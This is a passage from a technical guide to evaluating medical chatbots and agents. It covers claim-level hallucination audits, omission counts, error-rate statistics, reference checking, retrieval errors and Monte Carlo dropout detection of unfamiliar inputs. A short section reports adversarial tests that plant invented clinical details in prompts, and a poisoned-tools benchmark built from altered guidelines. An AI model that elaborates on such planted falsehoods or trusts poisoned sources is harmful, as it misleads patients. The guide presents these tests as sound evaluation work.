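| Contradicts the record or conversation | Input-conflicting | None (the test supplied no records) | No separate category |
| Invented reference | Research, partly memory-based | Unverifiable citations | Hallucination |
| Accepts a false premise | No separate type | Fabricated appliances, fabricated protocols, misattributed discoveries | No separate category |
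| Omission | None | None | Omission |

Allaf and Ozcan's seventh category, a lack of expressed doubt, concerns wording rather than content. The last row of the table matters most for safety, because an accurate reply that gave a suicidal person no crisis line could pass an audit based on either of the first two schemes.

Raters also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, four experts reviewed GPT-5's treatment recommendations. The model repeatedly suggested 4 mg of zoledronic acid every six months for three years, a schedule from osteoporosis practice that cancer specialists do not recognise. Three experts called this incorrect and one called it a hallucination, so the hallucination rate depended on who was rating. All four could instead have recorded that the advice conflicted with oncology guidelines.

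Raters can also disagree about whether a text supports a claim. Kim and colleagues reproduce an example in which a clinical note records that a patient denied edema (swelling from trapped fluid), and a model's summary states that she denied leg swelling. They count the leg swelling as hallucinated because edema can affect any part of the body. But if she has no edema anywhere, she has none in her legs, so the summary's claim follows from the note. Raters need a written rule on whether such claims count as supported.

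### Auditing replies claim by claim

The audit first splits each reply into single claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. For example, the cataract patient might ask whether to stop the eye drops. The agent replies that it is glad the eye is healing well, that the patient, who is ten days past surgery, should continue the drops until four weeks have passed, and that stopping early can let inflammation return. It adds that a national leaflet called *Drops After Cataract* also accepts two weeks.

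| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The eye is healing well | Patient record | Not found |
| The operation was ten days ago | Patient record | Supported |
| Use the drops for four weeks | Clinic's leaflet | Supported |
| Stopping early can let inflammation return | Clinic's leaflet | Supported |
| A leaflet called *Drops After Cataract* exists | Publisher's list | Not found |
| Two weeks is also acceptable | Clinic's leaflet | Contradicted |

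A patient might take the first claim as reassurance, even though it looks like politeness and nobody has examined the eye. The rules for splitting text into claims should therefore cover friendly remarks that imply a medical fact.

Every verdict on a claim should cite a named source, its date and the deciding passage. "Not found" should be separate from "contradicted", because an unsourced claim may still be true. In Allaf and Ozcan's study, software flagged 53 replies for numbers without verified support. The two researchers judged that 9 contained a wrong number, 36 were acceptable but unsourced and 8 could not be settled.

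A language model can split the text into claims and suggest passages if it first passes the planted-error test for graders. Semantic entropy can help to choose which claims to check first, but it cannot verify them. Scores for the quality of patient information cannot replace the check either. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* that differences in such scores do not establish that one chatbot is more accurate than another.

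The assessor then grades each unsupported claim by what could happen if the patient acted on it. Kim and colleagues adapt a scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). The invented leaflet would rank low on such a scale and the two-week advice higher, although both are false. The grade does not include how likely the patient is to act on the claim.

Two clinicians should rate a sample without seeing each other's verdicts. Percentage agreement can be misleading because most claims are supported. Suppose 20 replies contain 200 claims, and each clinician flags 6 as unsupported, but only 3 of these are the same. They agree on 194 of the 200 claims, or 97%, but on only 3 of the 9 that either flagged, and Cohen's kappa is 0.48. If a third clinician reviews the 6 disputed claims and upholds one, the final count is 4. The report should also give the number of claims flagged by both clinicians (3,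 or 1.5%) and by at least one (9, or 4.5%).

Clear criteria can make agreement much higher. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers rated 300 replies about nerve pain in diabetes and reached a kappa of 0.874 for safety. However, even a perfect kappa can mean very little when it rests on few cases. Allaf and Ozcan's raters had a kappa of 1.00 on three categories, but these categories occurred only three to six times in the 50 replies that both rated, and the researchers warn against treating this as proof of reliability.

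### Four errors, two rates

If 4 of the 200 claims in 20 replies are unsupported, 2% of claims are unsupported. If those 4 claims are spread over 3 replies, 15% of replies contain at least one. Both figures are correct, so developers and critics could each quote the one that suits them.

The share of replies with at least one unsupported claim is closer to what a patient experiences, but it rises with reply length. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being unsupported, 18% of replies with 10 claims would contain an error, as would 45% of replies with 30 claims. The share of claims that are unsupported falls when a model adds true but trivial statements. If 20 replies contained 200 claims, four of them unsupported, adding 200 such statements would halve the rate from 2% to 1%, but patients would still read the same four errors. A report should therefore give both rates and the average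 number of claims per reply.

An evaluation should also report the uncertainty in its error rate. With 3 faulty replies out of 20, the true share could be from about 3% to 38%. If only one of the four faulty claims could change what the patient does, the serious error rate is 0.5% of claims and 5% of replies.

Separating serious errors from the rest can change which model looks safest. Allaf and Ozcan put 100 orthodontic questions to five models without web search and found at least one hallucination in 449 of the 500 replies (89.8%). Only 65 replies (13.0%) contained a serious error, meaning one that could alter treatment, such as details of a protocol that does not exist. The share of replies with any hallucination ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3. The share with a serious error ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed reliably on this measure after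 correction for multiple comparisons.

The first ranking mostly reflected how the models cited literature. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 references per reply and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, so Llama had far more opportunities to get one wrong. The researchers defined serious and minor errors themselves, after the main analysis. Across the six definitions they tried, the overall error rate was still 2.1 to 7.9 times the rate of serious errors. The study was also too small to establish that the five models are equally safe.

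### Counting what is missing

A reader cannot identify omissions from the reply alone, so clinicians have to list the required content for each case before they see any replies. For a patient with new flashes of light after a cataract operation, the list might include advice to be examined the same day, a question about a shadow across the vision, and a number to call. The omission rate is the share of required items that are missing. If 20 cases have three required items each and the replies lack 6 of the 60, the rate is 10%.

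Evaluations need to report omissions and fabrications together because a model can reduce one by increasing the other. An agent that answered every message with "Please speak to your doctor" would fabricate nothing but leave out nearly all the relevant information.

Ni and colleagues show how different the rates of fabrication and omission can be. They had GPT-4o write 2,075 mental-health messages from combinations of user background, topic, circumstances and emotional tone, and sent each one to Llama 3.3. Three annotators labelled the replies, and senior experts settled disagreements. A reply had an omission if it lacked important content a reader could reasonably expect, including safety advice the user had not asked for.

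| Topic | Replies | With a hallucination | With an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
| Administrative and legal | 98 | 0% | 6.1% |
| All topics | 2,075 | 6.5% | 13.2% |

More than a third of replies to crisis messages omitted something important, compared with 11.2% of replies on all other topics. Counting only fabrications would have placed crisis messages among the safer topics.

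The researchers also compared failures with similar messages that got a good reply. Messages that led to omissions described the user's situation at greater length (21.6 words against 12.9) and were harder to read. The user's background made no detectable difference. The abstract also links failures to tone, but the researchers found no difference in tone or topic in this comparison. The topic result is not reassuring given the 36.2%, because part of the matching used the density of words about risk, which probably removed much of what makes a crisis message different.

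These rates come from one older model's single replies to messages that another model wrote. The study's definition also depends on what annotators expect, and the HealthBench physicians often disagreed about emergency referrals. A list of required items for each case would make the count easier to reproduce.

### Questions that contain a mistake

A patient might write, "My doctor put me on benazepril to thin my blood, so should I stop it before the dentist?" Benazepril is a blood pressure drug, not a blood thinner. A safe reply corrects this mistake before answering the question. A model that accepts the mistake may advise the patient to stop a drug they need.

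Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested large language models with invented clinical details. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), describes giving six models short and long versions of 300 clinical cases, each with one fabricated detail. The details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

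The models did so in 50% to 82% of cases. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made no significant difference. The warning is easy to add and worth having, but 44% is far too high for it to be the only safeguard.

The same group later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary that used AI to extract the results, gives a rate of 65% without the warning and 7.67% with it. If those figures are right, the newer model was no better by default but responded much better to the warning. Anyone relying on these figures should check them against the preprint.

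These percentages measure what a model does once a false detail is in the prompt, not how often it hallucinates in ordinary use. The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the 2025 test as unlike real practice because it misrepresents facts on purpose. That is fair, though patients do mishear drug names and records do contain mistakes. The hallucination rate in a given clinic has to be measured from that clinic's own transcripts.

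Allaf and Ozcan also found that consequential errors were more common in replies to questions with a planted falsehood (26.7%) than in other replies (1.8%). This difference is partly due to their method, because their software could record a fabricated protocol only where the question contained a falsehood. A more informative result is that falsehoods in realistic questions led to consequential errors almost as often (24.8%) as openly adversarial ones (29.0%).

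The phrasing of a false detail also affects whether models accept it. HLTH (2026) reports another Mount Sinai study in which models tended to treat confident clinical language as true. The assessor can therefore write each false premise twice, once in a patient's words and once in the style of a discharge letter.

Each false case also needs a matching true case, in which a real but rare test or drug replaces the invented one. Otherwise a model could score well by flagging everything unfamiliar. In a hypothetical test with 100 pairs, a warning raises the number of invented details that the model flags from 40 to 80, but also the number of real ones from 5 to 30. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the agent does next. Asking the patient a question does little harm, but telling them that their rare medicine does not exist could lead them to stop taking it.

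### Checking references

A reference needs three checks: whether the document exists, whether the author, title and date are right, and whether the document supports the claim. Software can do most of the first two by looking up the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) or searching databases such as PubMed.

A failed search does not prove that the model invented the reference. Databases miss some guidelines, books and preprints, and sometimes the lookup breaks down. In Allaf and Ozcan's study, 78 of the 500 replies counted as hallucinated only because a database request had failed. When these were no longer counted as hallucinated, the overall rate fell from 89.8% to 74.2%. "Could not check" should therefore be a separate outcome. For replies in which the software had verified no reference, the researchers looked up all 143 DOIs again and found that none existed.

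Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's were fabricated, depending on the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The percentage of references that are fabricated does not show how often a model avoids inventing references by giving none, so evaluations should also report the number of references.

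How much chatbots fabricate depends heavily on the task. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links or studies. Major health organisations have published a great deal on that vaccine. Some links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention no longer worked, but a dead link may once have led to a real page, which an archived copy can confirm.

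### What the headline rates count

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), an audit in BMJ Open, tested five freely available chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) with 50 questions each. The researchers rated 124 of the 250 replies (49.6%) as problematic, with 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly so. In April 2026 news outlets reported the result as chatbots getting half of health questions wrong.

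The label "problematic" covers much more than fabrication. The Telegraph India's *Do you use AI for medical advice, health research?* defines a problematic reply as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The raters also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. A reply could contain only true sentences and still give an unproven stem-cell treatment too much space. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* nevertheless describes half of the answers as inaccurate and incomplete.

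The researchers chose questions on subjects that attract misinformation (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and worded them to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They ran the tests in February 2025, and all five products have changed since. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that open-ended questions produced significantly more highly problematic replies than closed ones. Assessors can include open-ended questions in their own tests, because patients often ask them.

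No chatbot in the audit produced a fully accurate and complete reference list, and the median completeness score was 40%. This score measures how complete the references were, so it does not mean that the chatbots invented the other 60%.

A second figure appeared in October 2026, when Yesil (2026) reported in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* that nearly 24% of answers were inaccurate. Yesil does not name the study behind the figure, but the figure and the four models match those in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which Penn State publicised in *Calling Doctor GPT* in May 2026. That paper dates from June 2025 and covers GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B, which were several generations old by October 2026.

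In that study, 34 participants in a week-long university competition wrote 212 prompts about real or imagined health concerns, and nine board-certified physicians judged the replies. About 76% were accurate, though sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 81%. There were only about 53 replies per model on average, so the differences Yesil reports between specialties, with obstetrics ahead of neurology, must rest on very few cases. The inaccurate replies also did not necessarily contain fabricated content.

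Newer products have done better in a small test. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, covers 11 replies each from ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 replies (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four each from Copilot and Gemini, and none met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. ChatGPT and Perplexity made no errors, but a product that made errors in 24% of its replies would have about a one in twenty chance of giving 11 error-free replies.

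Developers publish their own hallucination rates, usually in the system card, a technical report that accompanies a new model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the version with extended reasoning had a 65% lower share of false claims than its predecessor, o3, and a 78% lower share of replies with at least one major error. For difficult HealthBench conversations, the company reported a hallucination rate of 1.6%, compared with 12.9% for o3.

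OpenAI reported these results itself, using prompts it chose, and a language model graded the replies. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times. An assessor who finds a similar figure for a current model should check the denominator, the share of replies that declined to answer, who or what graded them, and whether web search was on, because a rate measured with search on does not apply to a hospital that turns it off.

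### What retrieval fixes and what it adds

The most common remedy for fabrication is retrieval from a collection of trusted documents. Kim and colleagues found that search and prompting the model to reason step by step each reduced hallucinations, but many remained.

How often a chatbot hallucinates depends heavily on the documents it is given. In 2025, Japanese researchers tested chatbots on 62 questions about cancer. Without documents, about 40% of the replies contained a hallucination. With Google search results, the rate was 6% for GPT-4 and 10% for GPT-3.5. With material from the national cancer information service, it was 0% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3.5. The chatbots with retrieval sometimes gave no answer when their documents did not cover the question. Zero hallucinations in 62 questions is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

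Training a model on medical text does not remove the need for retrieval. In a later version of their paper, Kim and colleagues compared 11 models on seven tasks. The median share of replies without a hallucination was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. Doctors attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge.

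Retrieval does little to prevent such errors. The eye clinic's agent had the correct leaflet in its prompt when it let a patient stop the drops after ten days, but it had the date of the operation wrong. Omissions can also remain, because the model may drop a warning that the passage contains, or the search may return the page on dosage and miss the page on side effects.

Retrieval also introduces errors that a model on its own would not make. The search may find the leaflet for a different operation, or last year's version. The model may merge two passages, so that the dose for one drug ends up next to the name of another. It may also cite a real document that does not support the claim. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that retrieving a false passage can be worse than retrieving none.

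*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a way to test part of this. Each of its 500 hospital cases includes an authentic guideline excerpt and an altered copy, and the model has to choose the more trustworthy one. A hospital could replace the altered copy with a superseded guideline, which is a more likely problem than sabotage.

For an agent with retrieval, the assessor has to check every claim against both the retrieved passage and an independent, current source:

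| | True according to the independent source | False according to the independent source |
|---|---|---|
| In the retrieved passage | Correct | The document is wrong, outdated or about something else |
| Not in the retrieved passage | Correct, but from the model's training or a guess | Fabricated or misremembered |

Checking an answer against both the passage and the independent source can catch a dose that is outdated in the passage. It can also catch a correct guess that the passage doesn't support, which matters because the system's next guess may be wrong.

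Running the same cases with and without retrieval shows whether retrieval reduces errors overall, but the total can hide new ones. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 12 false claims without retrieval and 5 with it. Two of the 5 also appeared without retrieval, and the other 3 come from an old leaflet in the collection, so retrieval removed 10 errors and added 3. Deleting the leaflet would remove those 3, but changing the model probably would not.

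## Measuring behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A health dialogue system can do well on every message its designers expected and still fail on unfamiliar ones. Patients ask about illnesses it wasn't designed to cover or medicines released last month, and they use words its annotators didn't anticipate. An assessor needs to know whether the system detects that such messages are unfamiliar, and whether its replies are still safe when it doesn't.

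### What counts as unfamiliar

An intent classifier learns from a fixed list of labelled sentences, so anyone with access to the list can check how closely a message resembles those sentences. For an eye clinic's classifier, a question about a parking permit is far from the training data. A report of double vision is near it because the subject and most of the words are familiar, even though the symptom is not on the list.

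With a large language model, outsiders don't know what the training text contained. A sentence that looks strange to a tester may have appeared on thousands of web pages. Assessors can still find material that is likely to be new to the model:

- drugs, recalls and guidelines that appeared after the training cut-off date the developer states
- documents that were never public, such as a hospital's own protocols
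- well-known questions with a change that alters the answer

The model's training cut-off date is approximate, and it matters less if the agent can search the web. A message can also resemble the model's training data but be unlike anything in the system's tests, in which case nobody has tested how the system handles it.

The table lists shifts to test, with invented examples for an eye clinic's agent that calls or messages patients after cataract surgery.

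| Shift | Example | A sound response |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic request | "Can you renew my parking permit?" | Says it can't help with this |
| Condition outside the design | "My chest has felt tight since breakfast" | Directs the patient to urgent care |
| Rare disease | A patient with Stickler syndrome, which raises the risk of retinal detachment, mentions one new floater | Tells the optometrist about both |
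| Drug or guidance newer than the model | A question about drops launched last month | Looks them up or refers the patient to a pharmacist |
| Lay or dialect wording | "There's cobwebs drifting about in my eye" | Records new floaters |
| Typing errors | "flahses at the side sinse last nite" | Records flashing lights |
| Another language | "Veo destellos desde anoche" (I've been seeing flashes since last night) | Records flashing lights, or finds someone who speaks Spanish |
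| Familiar question in altered form | "No flashes in my good eye, only in the one you did" | Records flashing lights |

The correct behaviour depends on how the input is unfamiliar. When the subject is new, the system should detect this and respond differently. Dialect and typing errors don't change the medical content, so the system should give the same answer as for standard wording. An agent that sent every dialect speaker to a human operator would serve those patients badly, even if it detected unfamiliar wording perfectly. In the last row, the familiar words "no flashes" suggest the wrong answer, so the system has to respond to the change in the input.

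### Monte Carlo dropout

One way to detect unfamiliar messages is to disturb the network and see whether its answer changes. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same message through the network many times, and averages the resulting probabilities.

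If there are *T* passes and pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the probability of intent *k* in pass *t*, the average for that intent is

p̄ₖ = (pₖ⁽¹⁾ + pₖ⁽²⁾ + … + pₖ⁽ᵀ⁾) / *T*

and the uncertainty score is the entropy of the averages, −(p̄₁ ln p̄₁ + p̄₂ ln p̄₂ + …).

An invented classifier with three intents (knee pain, headache and cough) receives a question about wifi. The first pass gives 90% to knee pain, the second 90% to headache and the third 90% to cough, with 5% for each of the other two intents. Each pass looks confident, but the averages are one third each, and their entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible with three intents. If all three passes had given 90% to knee pain, the entropy would have been 0.39. The method can therefore expose a confident error that a single softmax output would hide, if the passes disagree.

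### The York experiment

Aftab, Gautam and colleagues (2022) tried this on a symptom classifier in *Robust Intent Classification using Bayesian LSTM for Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, and the York thesis reuses the experiment. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, to assign messages to 25 symptoms such as knee pain, blurry vision and "hard to breath". They used a public dataset of 6,661 items, with 5,661 for training and 1,000 for testing.

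At test time, each message went through the network 100 times with 70% of the units in the dropout layers switched off. Within a pass, the same units stayed off for every word of the message. Aftab says the high rate was deliberate because the remaining 30% of units retain enough evidence from a familiar message for the passes to agree, while an unfamiliar message produces a different guess each time.

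For unfamiliar messages, the researchers took 1,000 from a benchmark of requests that an assistant is not designed to handle. None concerned medicine.

The classifier got 99.4% of the familiar messages right, which is six errors in 1,000, three of them on stomach aches. Mean entropy was 0.098 on familiar messages and 2.025 on off-topic ones, about 20 times as high. (The thesis reprints the table of results with some different counts per symptom, which add up to 986 instead of 1,000.)

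Both publications print the same ten messages, which the paper describes as randomly selected (quotation marks show the original wording):

| Message | Entropy | Predicted symptom |
|---|---|---|
| A heavy head and trouble thinking | 0.029 | Headache |
| A burning feeling in a shoulder muscle | 0.055 | Muscle pain |
| "i can hardly breathe" | 0.071 | Hard to breathe |
| Internal pain that comes with every cold | 0.327 | Internal pain |
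| Vertigo and a strange feeling in the morning | 0.507 | Feeling dizzy |
| "am i connected to wifi" | 1.057 | Feeling cold |
| The time left on a 0% interest rate | 1.110 | Shoulder pain |
| "what casino game has the best odds" | 1.862 | Injury from sports |
| A request for a warning when a phone battery runs low | 2.134 | Neck pain |
| A question about a microwave's warranty | 2.302 | Skin issue |

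The highest familiar score is 0.507 and the lowest off-topic score is 1.057, so any threshold between them classifies all ten messages correctly. The midpoint is about 0.78, so 0.8 is a reasonable threshold.

With 25 symptoms, the maximum entropy is ln 25, or about 3.22, assuming the published figures use natural logarithms. The entropy for the wifi question is only a third of that maximum. A designer who had not seen these examples and set the threshold at half the maximum, 1.61, would have let through two of the five off-topic messages. One of them is the wifi question, which the classifier would have recorded as a report of feeling cold.

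An entropy *H* can also be expressed as e^*H*, the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. That gives 1.7 symptoms for the dizziness complaint and 2.9 for the wifi question. The off-topic mean of 2.025 corresponds to 7.6 symptoms out of 25. So the classifier still strongly prefers some symptoms to others when the message has nothing to do with any of them, contrary to the thesis's prediction that the averaged output for an unfamiliar message will be "very close to uniform".

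### From two means to a detection rate

A clinic that installs this detector needs to know how many unfamiliar messages it will catch and how many ordinary patients it will stop by mistake. Neither publication reports these figures, and they cannot be calculated from the two means.

They do set limits. Entropy can't be negative, so if a share *f* of familiar messages scored 0.8 or more, the mean would be at least 0.8 × *f*. A mean of 0.098 therefore allows at most 0.098/0.8, or 12%, of familiar messages above the threshold. For the off-topic messages, the worst case is that every missed one scored just under 0.8 and every caught one scored the maximum. The share caught, *d*, would then satisfy

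3.22 × *d* + 0.8 × (1 − *d*) = 2.025

which gives *d* = 0.51. So the means guarantee only that the detector catches about half of the off-topic messages while stopping no more than one familiar message in eight. The ten printed examples add little. Catching five out of five is compatible with a true detection rate of 55%.

The real performance was probably much better than that, since Aftab describes a scatter plot in which familiar messages cluster tightly at low entropy and off-topic messages occupy a separate region. A clinic cannot determine the miss rate from this description, but the researchers could calculate it from their 2,000 scores.

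Detectors are best compared by their detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, because any detector can catch every unfamiliar message by stopping all messages. The assessor scores a set of familiar messages and chooses the threshold that stops a stated share of them, often 5%, which is the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar messages that the same threshold stops. Research papers often report the same result as "FPR95", the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through when 95% of familiar ones do. An FPR95 of 20% is therefore a detection rate of 80% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

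In a hypothetical test, an eye clinic's detector stops 50 of 1,000 familiar messages, 480 of 500 off-topic messages (far inputs) and 150 of 500 reports of symptoms the system wasn't designed to handle (near inputs). It therefore detects 96% of far inputs but only 30% of near ones. A combined rate of 63% would be misleading because it depends on the mix of inputs the tester chose. AUROC has the same problem, and it also averages over false-alarm rates too high for any clinic to accept.

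A threshold chosen to stop 5% of the familiar messages in one sample can stop more or less than 5% in another, so it needs to be checked on a second sample. Messages from patients using the deployed system may also differ from those in both samples.

When unfamiliar messages are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 messages are unfamiliar. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate stops 490 of the 9,800 familiar ones. If it detects 96% of the unfamiliar messages, it also stops 192 of those, and 28% of its alarms are genuine. If it detects 30%, it stops 60, and 11% of its alarms are genuine. The people who handle the alarms should know this in advance, or they will soon start to ignore the alarms.

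### The missing test of near inputs

The off-topic messages in the York experiment concern casinos, batteries and credit cards, all far from medicine. A patient who asks a symptom checker about these is unlikely to come to harm if it handles the question badly. The dangerous off-topic messages are medical ones, such as a question about diabetes put to a COVID symptom checker. Aftab and colleagues give this example but did not test anything like it.

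There is good reason to expect worse results on near inputs. The thesis attributes the high entropy to a lack of relevant features, which makes the prediction vary from pass to pass. But a medical message does contain relevant features. If a patient writes "my ankle has swollen up and gone hot" to the 25-symptom classifier, the word "ankle" may lead nearly every pass to predict "foot ache". The entropy is then low, and the detector accepts the "foot ache" label for what could be an infection or blood clot. In the thesis's first prototype, a worry about "eye discomfort" led to the flashing-lights questionnaire in much the same way, although that prototype did not use dropout.

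The researchers could have tested this with the data they had, by training the classifier on 24 of the 25 symptoms and using every sentence about the remaining one as the unfamiliar set. If "blurry vision" is left out, the test shows whether the network becomes uncertain or classifies those sentences as "feeling dizzy". Repeating this for each symptom gives a separate detection rate for each, and training 25 small networks takes little compute. Symptoms that resemble another on the list, such as muscle pain and joint pain, will probably be hardest to detect. An assessor should also write some messages about serious conditions that don't resemble any symptom on the list.

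Aftab and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 off-topic messages is a small sample, and the thesis calls for larger and more diverse samples. Diversity matters more than size, because another 100,000 questions about phone batteries would make the estimate more precise without testing how the system responds to an unlisted symptom.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a simpler detector. A message with an entropy of 2.025 across 25 symptoms can't have a top averaged probability above 58%, so a rule that stopped anything below 70% would have caught it too. In the scatter plot, off-topic messages also had markedly lower confidence than familiar ones. A single pass without dropout might have given higher confidence, as the theory predicts, but the researchers don't report one. The results therefore show that off-topic messages stood out, but they don't establish that 100 passes were needed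 to distinguish them.

Finally, the score combines two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the average equals the average entropy of the single passes plus a term for the disagreement between them. In the three-intent example, each pass has an entropy of 0.39, and their disagreement adds the other 0.7. If a patient instead reports knee pain and a headache in one sentence, every pass might give 50% to each symptom. The entropy is then ln 2, or 0.69, and all of it comes from the message's ambiguity because the passes agree. The familiar message that scored 0.327 may be ambiguous in the same way, since it mentions internal pain and a cold, and "feeling cold" is also on the list. Reporting the disagreement separately would help distinguish an unfamiliar message from one that fits two known symptoms, and it needs no extra passes.

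### Repeated phrases in the dataset

The way the dataset was made may explain the suspiciously high accuracy of 99.4% on free-text symptoms. According to the description of Figure Eight's *Medical Speech Transcription and Intent*, contributors wrote phrases to describe a given symptom, and later jobs collected audio recordings of the accepted phrases. Each of the 6,661 items is a recording, so if two people read out the same phrase, they produce two items with identical text, and the York classifier used only the text.

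A random split puts many of these copies on both sides. If a phrase has *k* recordings, the chance that a copy in the test set has at least one twin among the 85% used for training is about

1 − 0.15^(*k* − 1)

which is 85% for two recordings and 98% for three. Neither York publication mentions removing duplicates or keeping the copies of a phrase together.

Wrong labels in the data provide further evidence, though not proof, that the same phrases appear in both the training and test sets. Figure Eight warns in its description of the data that some labels are incorrect. In a public copy, *Medical Transcription*, the sentence "I lose a lot of my hair" is labelled "Body feels weak", although "hair falling out" is one of the 25 symptoms. A classifier that had learned how people describe hair loss would choose "hair falling out" and be marked wrong. The York classifier made no errors on either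 symptom. It may have memorised such sentences together with their wrong labels, or the few mislabelled sentences may all have been in the training set.

The data and Aftab's code are public, so anyone can count how many of the 1,000 test sentences also occur word for word in the training set. Any overlap can be removed by splitting the data by phrase instead of by recording, so that all copies of a phrase fall on one side, and the experiment can then be rerun. Accuracy figures for this dataset may not be comparable across papers, because they split it differently. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition coupled LLM Modules for Medical Diagnostics* (2025), for example, trained on 381 of the items and tested on 5,895.

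Repeated phrases would affect the detector more than they would affect the accuracy figure. If the familiar test sentences were copies of training sentences, 0.098 is the mean entropy for sentences the network had already seen. Messages from real patients describing a listed symptom in their own words would have higher entropy, and a threshold that seemed to stop 5% of familiar messages might stop 20% or 30% of them. The developer would discover this after release and be under pressure to raise the threshold, which would let more unfamiliar messages through.

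### Other detectors

Monte Carlo dropout is one of several methods, and each has its own blind spot.

| Detector | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Stops a message if no intent scores high enough | Messages that fit one intent better than the rest, however badly |
| Entropy over dropout passes | Stops a message if the averaged output is spread out | Messages on which all passes make the same mistake |
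| Raw scores | Adds up exp(score) over all intents and takes the logarithm, so that a low total signals an unfamiliar message | Unfamiliar messages to which the network gives high raw scores |
| Distance | Turns each message into a list of numbers and measures how far it is from the nearest training messages | New symptoms described in familiar words |
| "Something else" class | Trains the classifier on examples of messages it should reject | Kinds of message that nobody collected |
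| Second model | Asks another language model whether the message is within the intended use | Messages that both models misread |

Raw scores can distinguish inputs that have the same top softmax probability. In the invented eye-clinic example, softmax gave the calls about flashing lights and swallowed eye drops the same top probability, 93.6%, but the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw scores is 14.07 for the flashing lights and 4.07 for the drops. This check takes one pass and almost no computing time. A distance measure might do worse on this pair because "my grandson has drunk my eye drops" shares several words with routine questions about eye drops.

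Aftab and colleagues seem too strict when they reject training on examples of unfamiliar messages, arguing that nobody can estimate how many are needed. A few hundred real messages from outside the intended use take little effort to collect, and training on them will help with others of the same kind. But they can't replace a test on kinds of message that the developer left out of training.

A hospital can't use Monte Carlo dropout on an agent built around a commercial language model, because it can't switch off units inside the network. Repeating the question and comparing the answers is not equivalent, because only the choice of words varies while the network stays the same. A distance detector or a second model can run as a separate component in front of any product. The distance detector needs a store of in-scope messages, ideally real ones from the clinic, and the assessor should measure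 how often it detects unfamiliar inputs that resemble in-scope ones before relying on it.

The agent's own behaviour can also serve as the detector. The assessor counts a reply as an alarm if the agent asks for clarification, looks the matter up, declines to answer or refers the patient to someone. Suppose a tester sends 60 questions about drugs approved after the model's cut-off date and 60 matching questions about older drugs of the same class. If the agent raises an alarm for 42 of the new drugs and 9 of the old ones, its detection rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. This method has no adjustable threshold, so the report has to give both rates. Changing the agent's instructions usually raises or lowers both together.

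### Exam questions with a changed answer

Language models are trained on so many medical exam questions that a high score may reflect recall of common patterns. Researchers can test whether a model uses the facts in the question by changing a familiar question so that the usual answer becomes wrong.

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions. Some include a familiar cue and a fact that rules out the conclusion it usually suggests. For example, one patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a brain bleed in medical questions, but was born without a brain and so cannot have a brain bleed. Others give a test result near the usual cut-off for treatment, with context that makes the cut-off inapplicable. In 53 questions, one option is to seek more information.

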